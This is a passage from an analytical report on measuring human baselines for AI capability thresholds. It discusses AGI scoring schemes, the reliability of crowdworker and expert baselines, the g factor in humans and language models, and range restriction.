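Calculating the maximum instead of measuring it requires an assumption about how scores are distributed. If scores were exactly normal, the best of 8 billion people would lie about 6.4 SD above the mean, at an IQ of 196. Standard adult IQ tests stop at about 160, or 4 SD, because publishers have only a few thousand people to set the scale with. At 5 SD the normal curve predicts about one person in 3.5 million, so even a rough check of its shape there would take tens of millions of test-takers, and nobody can check it at 6.4 SD. If the true distribution has a heavier tail, meaning more extreme scores than a normal curve predicts, the best person is further out. A rule that used the 6.4 figure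 would therefore depend on extrapolating from the middle of the distribution to a region with no data.

The 99th percentile is a reasonable compromise between the median and the maximum. In a sample of 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.12 SD, which is three times the median's and a third of the variation in the top score. It is still far below the human ceiling, because 1 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, or 80 million, would score above it.

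### "A Definition of AGI" and its score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, compares AI with a well-educated adult but sets that level without testing any such adults. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities group together, and gives each one 10 points out of 100. It then divides those points among narrower skills. For example, the points for general knowledge are split equally among common sense, science, social science, history and culture, with two points each.

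Assessors grade a system against descriptions and sample questions, and can add the best tests available at the time. The grading doesn't rely on a fixed dataset because a system can do well on one without having mastered the task. This method allows two graders to arrive at different scores, and leaves readers to decide whether a given grader was reasonable.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
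|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the paper, a score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, so GPT-5's 57 per cent does not mean that it beat 57 per cent of people. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of people with degrees would miss both. The median educated adult would therefore score below 100 per cent, and a threshold set there is above the typical human. The paper does not give the size of the gap, which will remain unknown until someone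 gives the test to a few hundred such adults.

Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its ten headings in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling on a few favourable ones. But the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough, so an assessor would have to decide that before applying it.

The total also depends heavily on how one adds up the parts. The authors themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory at all, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for such gaps. The alternative is a family of averages,

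M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p),

where the *s* values are the ten scores and *p* sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. On that measure GPT-5 drops to 24 per cent from 58, the figure in an earlier version of the definition, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

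A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one millionth of full marks. The geometric mean is then 16 per cent. Using one thousandth, which is no less sensible, would make it 31 per cent. The strict version of the score therefore depends partly on a number chosen to avoid a result of zero.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights and proposes giving more weight to the abilities most closely tied to general intelligence in people. Reynolds's illustrative weights range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed. The main complaint was that equal weighting is too lenient on systems that cannot store memories, yet these weights lower memory storage from 10 per cent to 7. Applying them to the table above would raise GPT-5's score to about 64 per cent. Reynolds also objects to testing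 a system only once, because an ability that disappears when a session ends may have been an effect of the context the system was given.

The same model, with almost the same test results, scores 24, 57 or 64 per cent depending on the formula used to combine them. It would have crossed a threshold set at half of human level under two of the formulas but not the third. A rule that uses such a score has to specify the formula as well as the threshold.

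The 2025 figures are now out of date, but in August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, also took its scores from the original table. In October 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gave a forecast instead of a new score. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

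### What spoils real baselines

The standard error of 0.04 SD assumes a random sample of people who try hard and work alone. Most published baselines include little information for checking this assumption, and many AI tests have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Just over half (51.5 per cent) included no human evaluation, and another 27.7 per cent gave a human score without the number of participants. About one report in five gave both. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers note that studies may have been careful even if they left out these details, but readers cannot tell whether they were.

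They then measured how much the missing details matter. In their main study, 120 people answered questions on 960 images from ten of these tests. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked, and the question appeared either before or after it. Among the 100 online participants, accuracy rose from 66.9 per cent with the brief view and the question afterwards to 81.0 per cent with unlimited viewing and the question first. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the humans under the first condition and 6 under the second. The models and questions were the same, so seven of the "better than human" results depended on how the researchers had tested the humans.

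Published scores can be even further off. On V\*, a test that involves finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95 per cent, but participants in Kang and colleagues' most favourable condition scored 60.6 per cent with only two answers to choose from. The comparison is rough because the study used 96 of the questions and a different answer format. Much of the gap is probably due to participants being unable to zoom in, and some targets may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend the most favourable condition as a standard reference but warn that it is not a human ceiling.

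People sometimes score low on a test because the answer key is flawed. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) examined nine tests of abilities such as detecting irony and making moral judgments. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On one test, about social support, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model that scored 90 per cent on such a test would look far better than a typical person, although it might only be good at predicting the opinions of whoever wrote the key. The paper also notes that a surprising number of tests claim to measure human-like performance without any human data.

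#### Crowdworkers

Researchers who collect human baselines often hire crowdworkers, people who complete short online tasks for pay. Crowdworkers choose to sign up, have internet access and have some practice at tests, so they are not a random sample of the public, and hiring more of them doesn't correct for that. They may also ask an AI for the answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites estimates that between 5 and 35 per cent of survey respondents use language models.

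If 5 per cent of participants cheat by using AI, and their answers all land in the top half of the results, the measured median is really the 53rd percentile of unaided people, an error of about 0.07 SD. If 35 per cent cheat, it is the 77th percentile, an error of 0.74 SD, or more than 18 times the sampling error for 1,000 people. The maximum is more vulnerable, because a single cheat can set it. On a task at which AI already beats everyone in the sample, the score recorded as the human maximum may well be an AI's.

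Low effort, by contrast, lowers the measured median. If a tenth of participants click through without reading and score at the bottom, the apparent median is the 44th percentile of those who tried. A baseline that is too low makes a safety trigger fire early, which wastes money, while a baseline contaminated by AI makes it fire late.

Attention checks catch some careless participants. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) used 40 crowdworkers for each of twelve languages and replaced 39 people who had left answers incomplete, failed attention checks, or responded in less than a second or more than a minute. Such screening is sensible, but even with perfect participants, the median of 40 people has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, five times that of a sample of 1,000.

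#### Experts

Expert samples are smaller because experts are scarce and expensive. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes contests in which AI systems compete with groups of about ten professional forecasters on around 100 questions. With ten people, the median has a standard error of nearly 0.4 SD. The top score is on average about 1.5 SD above the expert mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 SD.

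These contests also combine the experts' predictions into one forecast, which some researchers call "superforecaster level". The combined forecast represents neither a typical expert nor the best one. It is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it because their errors partly cancel, so a system could be more accurate than every forecaster in the group and still be less accurate than the combined forecast.

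#### Tools and format

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and giving human participants the same tools. This is fair but hard to apply. If a test of historical memory allows internet search, it no longer measures memory in either the humans or the AI. If the tool is itself an AI assistant, the human baseline rises with every new release unless the rule fixes a date, as OpenAI's does.

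Even with equal access, humans and models may not be tested under equal conditions. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models of 2025 did worse than most humans on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they received the puzzles as images. When the puzzles were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans. The setup around the model also affects the score. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments with the standard setup, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A trigger has to specify which of these scores counts. For a dangerous ability, it is safer to use the higher score, because someone who wants to misuse the system will look for the setup that works best.

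Standards for reporting human baselines exist for some high-stakes tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for tests of chemical and biological danger, recommends that developers report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Those without a human comparison should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the list. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

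### What each benchmark would cost

*A Penny for Your Prompts* paid its participants $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour. At that rate, if a full set of tasks for the ten faculties takes five hours, paying 1,000 people would cost $75,000. Reaching people who never sign up for online surveys and supervising participants in person to stop them from using AI would add to that. Writing and protecting the held-out tasks might well cost more than the participants. Still, this is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, and once a trusted body has measured a median, every developer can use it until the tasks leak or the population changes.

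Measuring the 99th percentile as precisely as the median would require nearly 9,000 people and about $670,000 in payments. No such calculation is possible for the maximum. Testing a million people would cost $75 million, and the top score would still vary by 0.25 SD and fall well short of the best living person's score. Testing all of humanity for one hour at the same hourly rate would cost $120 billion.

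To find the human ceiling, assessors would test people with a reputation for being the best. In some fields this takes almost no effort. Chess players have ratings, and a program can play the champion or be compared with the champion's recorded games. Mathematics and programming contests also publish their results. These records only cover people who chose to compete, but that may be good enough when the prizes attract most of the talent.

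Many other fields have no record to consult. A company could pay ten leading virologists $200 an hour to take an eight-hour test, for a total of $16,000, but it would not know whether the best virologist was among them or how well a one-day test reflects years of laboratory work. Some ceilings, such as Hassabis's, also include people who have died and can't be tested. A panel of physicists would have to decide whether a system had equalled Einstein by judging the importance of its discoveries, and they might need years to agree.

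## The g factor and whether ability has a single level

Google DeepMind's protocol gives each system ten percentiles, but a rule that refers to "the human level" needs a single number. One number would be enough if people who ranked high on one ability ranked equally high on all the others. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century and found that human abilities are roughly halfway between unrelated and perfectly correlated.

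### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well in one academic subject tended to do well in others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Later researchers found positive correlations between almost all mental tests, across many cultures, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation between any two is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

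Spearman proposed that all the tests draw on one general ability, which he called *g*. To extract it, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests, calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is called the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that first removes the variation unique to each test. The correlation between a test and the resulting factor is the test's *loading*. If two tests have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

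Suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. All the loadings are then equal, at √0.5, or about 0.71. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the square of its SD) that the factor explains, so g explains half the variance in each test. The first principal component explains a little more, because it also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each test. With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, its share is

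(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* = (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55 per cent.

The figures for real tests are similar. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 per cent as typical, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 per cent. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that researchers looking for a general factor expect it to explain 30 to 50 per cent, and at least twice as much as the next factor.

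That is a strong regularity by the standards of psychology, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained. In the ten-test example, a person's best ability is on average about 2.2 SD above their worst, or 33 points on the IQ scale. A "typical human", in the sense of someone exactly average in g, would usually have a best ability near the 86th percentile and a worst one near the 14th.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

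Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, from which *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten headings, arranges human abilities in three layers. It combines the ideas of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of factor-analytic studies. The bottom layer consists of dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle layer consists of about 16 broad abilities, including *fluid reasoning* (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is g. Since the late 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests to reflect CHC theory.

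The broad abilities correlate with one another somewhat more strongly than single tests do. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined 60 articles and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on g and processing speed a lower one, which is why Reynolds wanted to give reasoning more weight in an AI's score.

*A Definition of AGI* adopts the middle layer but leaves out the top one, g. Anyone can add up its ten scores, whether or not they correlate. A person's g score, by contrast, can be used to predict, imperfectly, how that person will do on a test they have never taken, because human abilities do correlate. A total of 57 per cent for an AI system would support the same kind of prediction only if abilities also correlated across AI systems.

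### Why abilities correlate

Krakauer distinguishes two senses of g that people often confuse. *Psychometric g* is the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes. *Psychological g* is a single thing in the mind or brain that causes that regularity. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, suggested the speed or efficiency of neural processing, and other researchers have proposed a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. If some such quantity limited performance on every task, engineers might be able to measure its counterpart in a machine and say what level the machine had reached.

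The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a general ability. If the mind contained a great many small, unrelated processes and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about half their processes, and their scores would correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would then find a g that explained half the variance, even though this mind had no general ability.

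*Process overlap theory* (2016) is related to Thomson's idea but more specific. In this theory, different tests use many of the same general processes, such as controlling attention, along with others specific to words, numbers or shapes. *Mutualism* (2006) instead attributes the correlations to development. In this model, abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn science.

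Mutualism predicts that loadings on g will increase as children get older. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, checked this with 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The loadings on g stayed about the same, while most loadings on specific abilities grew. This counts against mutualism at those ages, although the abilities could have strengthened one another mostly before the children started school. The result doesn't establish a common cause either. Krakauer cites in favour of g the finding that the factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, but this doesn't establish a common cause, because the factors from two large sets of tests would also correlate closely if both sets sampled Thomson's unrelated processes.

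The dispute matters more for an AI threshold than for an IQ test, which predicts equally well on any of these accounts. On all of them except the common cause, g summarises how human minds happen to be built or to develop in childhood. A machine with different components and no childhood might have abilities that hardly correlate. Even if a common cause exists in people, someone would have to show that machines have it too.

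### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman suspected that g matters less at the top of the ability range. He compared children with special educational needs with typically developing children and found lower correlations between tests among the typically developing children. Psychologists now call this pattern *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*. If the law holds, a single level describes people less well the more able they are, which is a problem for any benchmark that uses the best human minds.

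*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), the largest review of the law, covered 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. The average correlation between tests and the average loading on g both fell as ability rose, as the law predicts, and the effect stayed nearly constant over the century. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) covered only methodologically sound studies, 51 in all, with 264,300 participants. Most of the results again supported the law, in both children and adults, and the effects were large enough to matter in practice.

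A study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, which *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes, gives an idea of the size. The researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analysed their results on seven other tests. The first principal component explained 36.2 per cent of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6 per cent among the low scorers. By the formula above, those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical ability instead produced gaps of 6.7 and 5.3 percentage points. (Both correlations are low partly because splitting any group by ability shrinks the correlations within each half.)

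Part of the gap may not be real. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) point out that just over half the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the law. They also simulated test scores with no diminishing returns, using either a test with too many easy questions or a group selected for ability. A modern statistical method could not clearly distinguish these simulated scores from scores with a genuine effect.

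Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated a simpler cause. People who are ill, unmotivated or confused by the language do badly on every test they take that day. This puts them among the low scorers and strengthens the correlations between tests in that group, even if g is equally important at all levels.

Some studies have found little or no evidence that the g factor explains less of the variance at higher ability. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins at 7, 9 and 10 years old. The first component explained more variance in the lower-ability half of the sample, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant after age 7. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018), in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age*,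 found that years of education made no difference to the relation between fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. This is weaker counter-evidence, since years of education are only a rough guide to ability.

A modest effect still seems more likely than none, because the results point in the same direction in so many samples, including several where the result is not statistically significant on its own. The size of the effect at the very top is unknown. The Irish study compared the upper and lower parts of an ordinary school population, but the people who set field ceilings are rarer than one in a million, and nobody has tested enough of them to know how closely their abilities correlate.

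### Median on everything, best on everything

The correlations let us calculate how many people would meet a benchmark that covers several abilities. If ten abilities have normally distributed scores and each pair is correlated at 0.5, a person has a 1 in 11 chance of being above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

The second figure follows from a model in which each score is the sum of a general part *G*, shared by all ten abilities, and a separate part *E* for each ability. If all these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, any two scores correlate at 0.5. A person is above the median on an ability when *E* is greater than −*G*, and above the median on all ten when −*G* is smaller than all ten values of *E*. These eleven numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally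 likely to be the smallest. The chance that −*G* is the smallest is therefore 1 in 11.

By the same reasoning, −*G* is equally likely to be in any place in the order, so a person has a 1 in 11 chance of having any given number of above-median abilities, from none to ten. Adding these chances gives the share of people who would meet a less demanding requirement.

| Abilities above the median | Share of people, correlations of 0.5 | Share of people, no correlation |
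|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 | 55% | 62% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 45% | 38% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 27% | 5% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 18% | 1% |
| All 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

The result doesn't depend much on the exact correlation. Across Bryan and Mayer's range of correlations between broad abilities, about 10 to 15 per cent of people are above the median on all ten. Most people would therefore fail a benchmark of "median on everything", and a safety trigger that required it would not fire until an AI could do something most people can't. A benchmark meant to describe an ordinary person should require the median on five or six of the ten abilities.

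According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a system above the sample median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50 per cent of the sample. But if scores in the different faculties correlate with one another at 0.5, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would equal or beat only one person in eleven in all ten.

The gap is much wider at the 99th percentile. One person in a hundred reaches it on any given ability, but only about one in 100,000 reaches it on all ten, so a system that does is well beyond a one-in-a-hundred human.

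No one is the best in the world at everything. Even if two abilities correlate at 0.5, the odds are several thousand to one against the same person being the best of 8 billion at both, and they lengthen with each added ability. These odds are rough because they rely on the normal curve far out in its tail, but it is clear that as the threshold rises, people who meet it in one field become less likely to meet it in another.

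### Why g cannot locate the ceiling

Extending the g scale to the highest value any person has had would not give the human ceiling, because g measures only differences between people. If everyone's memory doubled overnight, the correlations between test scores would stay the same, and so would everyone's position on the scale. A test that every adult passes, such as following a simple conversation, has no variance and contributes nothing to g, even if passing it takes a great deal of computation. Much of what Hassabis means by the brain "as an architecture" does not contribute to g either, because people have it in common.

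Everyone on the g scale also has the same basic brain design. Comparing cars of the same model, some better maintained than others, would not show how fast that model could go with better fuel on a better road. Likewise, the highest g on record would only identify who did best relative to others on a certain set of tests.

*Binet's Error* argues that g doesn't capture how a single mind improves. According to the paper, processing speed has more to do with why one ten-year-old outscores another, while better control over thinking has more to do with why a ten-year-old outscores a six-year-old. If so, a child could become much more capable without any change in the factor that ranks children of the same age. Something similar could be true of a machine that improves from one version to the next.

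A single level of ability is even harder to defend for groups, which matters because Google's higher threshold for AI research refers to a team and Anthropic's to a whole research staff. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups have a general factor, the *c factor*, so that a group good at one task tends to be good at others. Rowe and colleagues found that, across 857 groups, this factor correlated only moderately (0.26) with performance on other tasks. Every study by researchers associated with Woolley had reproduced the factor, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. About 80 per cent of the studies were also too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. So a company that says its system matches "a team" can't rely on any established scale of team ability.

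### General factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can run the same analysis on machines by treating AI models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) made an early case for this approach, comparing it to work on intelligence in humans and animals and noting that until recently there had been too few capable models. A 2023 analysis of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, slightly above the human figure.

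Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 language models, which remained after they removed near-copies from 3,862 models in a public repository. Their 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance. They had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, based on CHC theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

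They offer some reasons why this factor was stronger than the human one. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions, and longer tests give more reliable scores, which correlate more strongly. In the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a full IQ test. However, even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

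The models also varied greatly in size, and those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on the general factor. This variation probably strengthened the correlations further. If psychologists tested seven-year-olds and adults together, they would also find a very strong g, because the adults would do better at nearly everything.

Newer studies find an even more dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The paper describes this as partly a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

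Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but most models had scores on only some of them. Nineteen had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

Much of the correlation between benchmarks across several years of releases arises because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. All the correlations remained positive, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance.

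| Sample | Number tested | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | Varies | Varies | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 models | 5 | 77% |

Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change.

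After removing the general factor from the five core benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that the average was −0.24. This is weaker evidence for specialisation than it seems. Subtracting a factor on which five tests load almost equally forces what is left of each model's scores to add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests that models differ in their balance between hard reasoning and routine execution.

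#### What the machine factor measures

These results give some support to single-number summaries such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan proposed to track alongside loss. If most benchmarks rise together, one number can rank models fairly well. But that number may not measure intelligence in the way g might in people. Krakauer points out that models are not a natural population. Developers design each one to improve on the last, train it on much the same internet text as its rivals, and tune it with known benchmarks in mind. Any of these could make scores rise together without a shared ability behind them. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence (how well a model handles new problems) or achievement (what it has learned), and they call it "artificial general ability" to avoid claiming too much.

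They also draw on an earlier proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to separate generality from level. Abilities are correlated among people of low ability, as they are among people of high ability, so general intelligence in the psychometric sense is present at every level. On this view, AGI should mean that a system's abilities are correlated, and a weak system could have it. Legg and Hassabis, by contrast, both use the term for a level that a system has to reach.

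The most serious problem for a threshold that refers to humans is that models can have a strong common factor and still compare very unevenly with people. Suppose three successive models score 0, 2 and 4 SD above the human average in programming, and 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 SD below it in remembering new information from one session to the next. The two abilities correlate perfectly across the models, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet the newest model is better than nearly every human at programming and worse than nearly every human at remembering new information, so no single human level describes it.

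The factor doesn't reflect an ability that all models lack completely. *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. A test on which every model scores zero has no variance, so an analyst would have to leave it out, just as a psychologist would leave out a test that every adult passes. An index made from the remaining tests could rise for years without any improvement in the missing ability, so a rule that compares AI with people has to compare them one ability at a time.

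## Range restriction and what it does to human comparisons

A rule-maker who compares AI with people one ability at a time has to know how much each ability matters. Most of the evidence comes from already selected groups, such as students, employees and professional athletes, and selection can make an important ability look unimportant.

Basketball is a simple example. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) reports that the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. That is more than 3 SD above the average for American men, so height evidently helps a great deal. But a researcher who studied only NBA players would probably find a much weaker relation between height and success, because almost all of them are tall and other differences, such as speed and skill, affect their success more. To learn how much height matters, the researcher would have to watch men of every height play.

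Psychologists call this *range restriction*. Scores vary less in a selected group, which usually makes correlations smaller than in the whole population. The size of a correlation depends on how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with the predictor (the measure used to forecast it), compared with how much has other causes. Selecting people on the predictor reduces the first but not the second. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates this with a sample of 5,000 in which the predictor and the outcome correlate at 0.60. In the half with the higher predictor scores, the correlation is 0.398, although the line that best predicts the outcome is the same as in the full sample.

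### Thorndike's correction

The standard correction for range restriction is named after Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who worked on selecting aircrew for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) devotes part of a chapter to the problem. Normally, the psychologists could see how well a test predicted success in training only among men who had scored well enough to be admitted. For one experimental group, the Air Forces avoided this problem by admitting about 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores.

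When nobody can run that experiment, a formula has to stand in for it. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's formula for selection directly on the predictor, which psychologists call Case II:

ρ = *r*(*S*/*s*) / √(1 + *r*²(*S*²/*s*² − 1))

*r* is the correlation in the selected group, *s* is the SD of the predictor in that group, *S* is its SD in the whole population, and ρ is the estimated correlation in the whole population. The formula assumes that the outcome rises with the predictor in a straight line and outcomes scatter equally around that line at every level of the predictor.

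Suppose an ability correlates at 0.50 with some achievement in the whole population, and researchers study only the 2 per cent of people who have the most of it. In a normal distribution, the SD of that group is about a third of the population's. Solving the formula for *r* gives

*r* = ρ(*s*/*S*) / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²(*s*/*S*)²) = (0.5 × 0.333) / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.111) ≈ 0.19.

The ability explains 25 per cent of the variance in achievement in the whole population, but less than 4 per cent among the top 2 per cent. It explains less in the top group because few people there are an SD apart in ability. One more SD of ability still adds half an SD of achievement on average.

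| People studied, by ability | SD as a share of the population's | Correlation with achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 2% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.15 |

As a sample becomes more selective, most of the drop in correlation comes early. Leaving out the lower half of the population already reduces the correlation by a third, so even a mildly selective sample can be misleading.

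The correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation. If researchers tested 100 people from the top 2 per cent and found a correlation of 0.19, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.37. After correction it would run from about 0 to 0.77, or from no relation to a very strong one. Pfaffel and colleagues note that the correction is generally less accurate when fewer applicants are selected, which is also when range restriction is most severe.

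*Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of admissions testing, argues that corrected figures can't be trusted until someone tests the assumptions behind them. It also says that testing companies prefer corrections that raise their results to ones that lower them. That is a fair criticism of their motives, but it does not make the uncorrected figure right. Pfaffel and colleagues point to a large literature in which corrected correlations were less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions failed in various ways. A corrected figure is therefore usually the better estimate, provided both standard deviations are known.

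### The dispute over job performance

Often nobody knows both, and industrial psychologists have argued about the consequences for decades. In a 1998 summary that became a standard reference in the field, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues cut the figure to 0.31, which lowers the share of variance in performance that ability explains from 26 per cent to about 10.

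Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accept the correction formulas but say that researchers had applied them to the wrong studies. In a *predictive* study, an employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired, so researchers can compare the spread of scores among applicants and employees. In a *concurrent* study, the employer tests people who already work there, and usually nobody knows the spread of the original applicants' scores. About 80 per cent of the studies were concurrent, but earlier reviews had corrected all the studies with ratios from the predictive ones. Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction in concurrent studies is usually small, because the employer had hired those people on some other basis, such as an interview. It would be large only if that basis correlated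 above 0.70 with the test and the employer had hired at most one applicant in ten. Where they had no sound estimate of the restriction, they made no correction.

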